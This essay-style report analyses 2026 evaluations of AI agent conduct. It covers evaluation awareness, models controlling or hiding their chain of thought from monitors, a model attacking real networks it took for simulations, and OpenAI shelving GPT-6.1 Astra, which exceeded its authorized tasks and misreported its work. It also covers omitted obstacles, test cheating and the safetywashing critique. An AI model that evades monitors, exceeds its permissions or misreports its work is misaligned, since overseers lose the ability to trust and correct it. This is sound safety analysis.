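Low rates are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model may recognise a test from clues such as artificial names in a document or a situation that seems too convenient. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they measure it by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

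Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and said that with so much awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's conduct either way.

OpenAI's replayed tasks were more convincing. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. But this check can't detect awareness that never appears in the reasoning, and Astra controls its reasoning unusually well. Financial Express reports on other tests in which models were told to alter their medium-length chains of thought. GPT-5.5 did so only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6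 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct.

The monitor flagged misconduct partly from the chain of thought, so if Astra writes down less of what would incriminate it, some of its improvement may only mean that its misconduct is harder to detect. This is less of a worry for the severity-3 flags than for the milder ones, because deleting data shows up in the model's actions, while overstated confidence may be visible only in its reasoning.

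METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a company that can detect cheating would probably detect something worse. If future models show far fewer faults, METR would worry more, because they might have learned to evade detection. Developers who train away the faults they see may end up with fewer faults or with better-hidden ones, and either result would lower the measured rate. Telling the two apart requires access to a company's training records and internal monitoring, which outside testers seldom have. METR's own agreement gave OpenAI the right to review its report.

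A model that believes it is in a simulation can also behave worse. If it mistakes a real network for a simulation, it may attack because it expects to do no harm. AISI says this happened in earlier incidents, when other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. AISI's 29.2% could also overstate the danger, if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

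An airline that checks a sample of last week's refunds has an advantage over a testing laboratory, because it sees how the agent handled real work rather than a test. But the check won't show what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as its first request for a $50,000 group booking.

### The release OpenAI shelved

Three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave up its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

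Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Jain described a conflict between keeping an agent within its permissions and having it push through obstacles, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a similar account of the choice OpenAI faced.

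When an airline's booking system refuses a payment, a persistent agent looks for another way, while a less persistent one gives up. Sometimes the refusal is a software fault and the airline wants the agent to work around it, but sometimes it is a limit that somebody set on purpose. Training that rewards finished jobs strengthens persistence in both cases, unless the grader also notices which obstacles were deliberate limits. Some gains in capability may therefore directly cause worse conduct in agents, because finishing long tasks depends partly on persistence.

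Sol, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are successive, increasingly capable models. On OpenAI's own tests, conduct improved sharply from Sol to Astra, then worsened with GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 came from the same developer as GPT-6 and followed it within weeks, so the two make a closer comparison than most. But this is one case, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures behind it. The company planned to investigate the cause of the decline, so persistence may not be the whole explanation.

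OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on Google DeepMind's test of easy questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to the system card, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought.

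OpenAI says it strengthened monitoring and security around the model and changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. These measures limit the harm from bad conduct but don't necessarily change the model's disposition. The alignment comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's decline OpenAI repaired or how. Omitting known obstacles also resembles failing to report work accurately, one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is plausible, but scores would also stay similar if nothing had changed.

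### Whether safety scores only track capability

Some tests that look like measures of good conduct mostly measure skill. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined each model's results on many ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results tracked it. A well-known test of truthfulness tracked it closely, as did the squared gap between stated confidence and result, which the Princeton group's predictability score is based on. A measure of calibration that depends less on accuracy did not. Safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge worsened as models became more capable, since a model that knows more chemistry also knows more about poisons.

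Ren and colleagues worried that a company could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The 2026 conduct tests seem fairly safe from this problem, because their results didn't improve steadily with capability. AISI's cheating rates didn't fall as capability rose, the GPT-5.6 family's office results didn't track capability, and GPT-6.1 Astra got worse as it became more capable.

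The companies don't all measure the same thing, however. Google's 2025 safety reports on its Gemini models tested whether a model could act by stealth and work out its own situation. A low score means that the model couldn't undermine its overseers, but it is little evidence of whether a model that could do so would. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, also from 2025, included coding problems that the model could not solve honestly, so a pass was almost certainly a cheat. Less cheating on these problems therefore can't be explained by a better programmer needing to cheat less often. Anthropic said at the time that the Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that invite them.

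Falling rates of this kind show that developers can improve conduct when they work on it, but they are weak evidence that conduct will improve by itself as time horizons lengthen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, telling reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". The date when an agent can do a job is therefore only the earliest date when companies might let it work unsupervised. For example, OpenAI had a more capable model nearly ready in September 2026 but held it back because of how it behaved.
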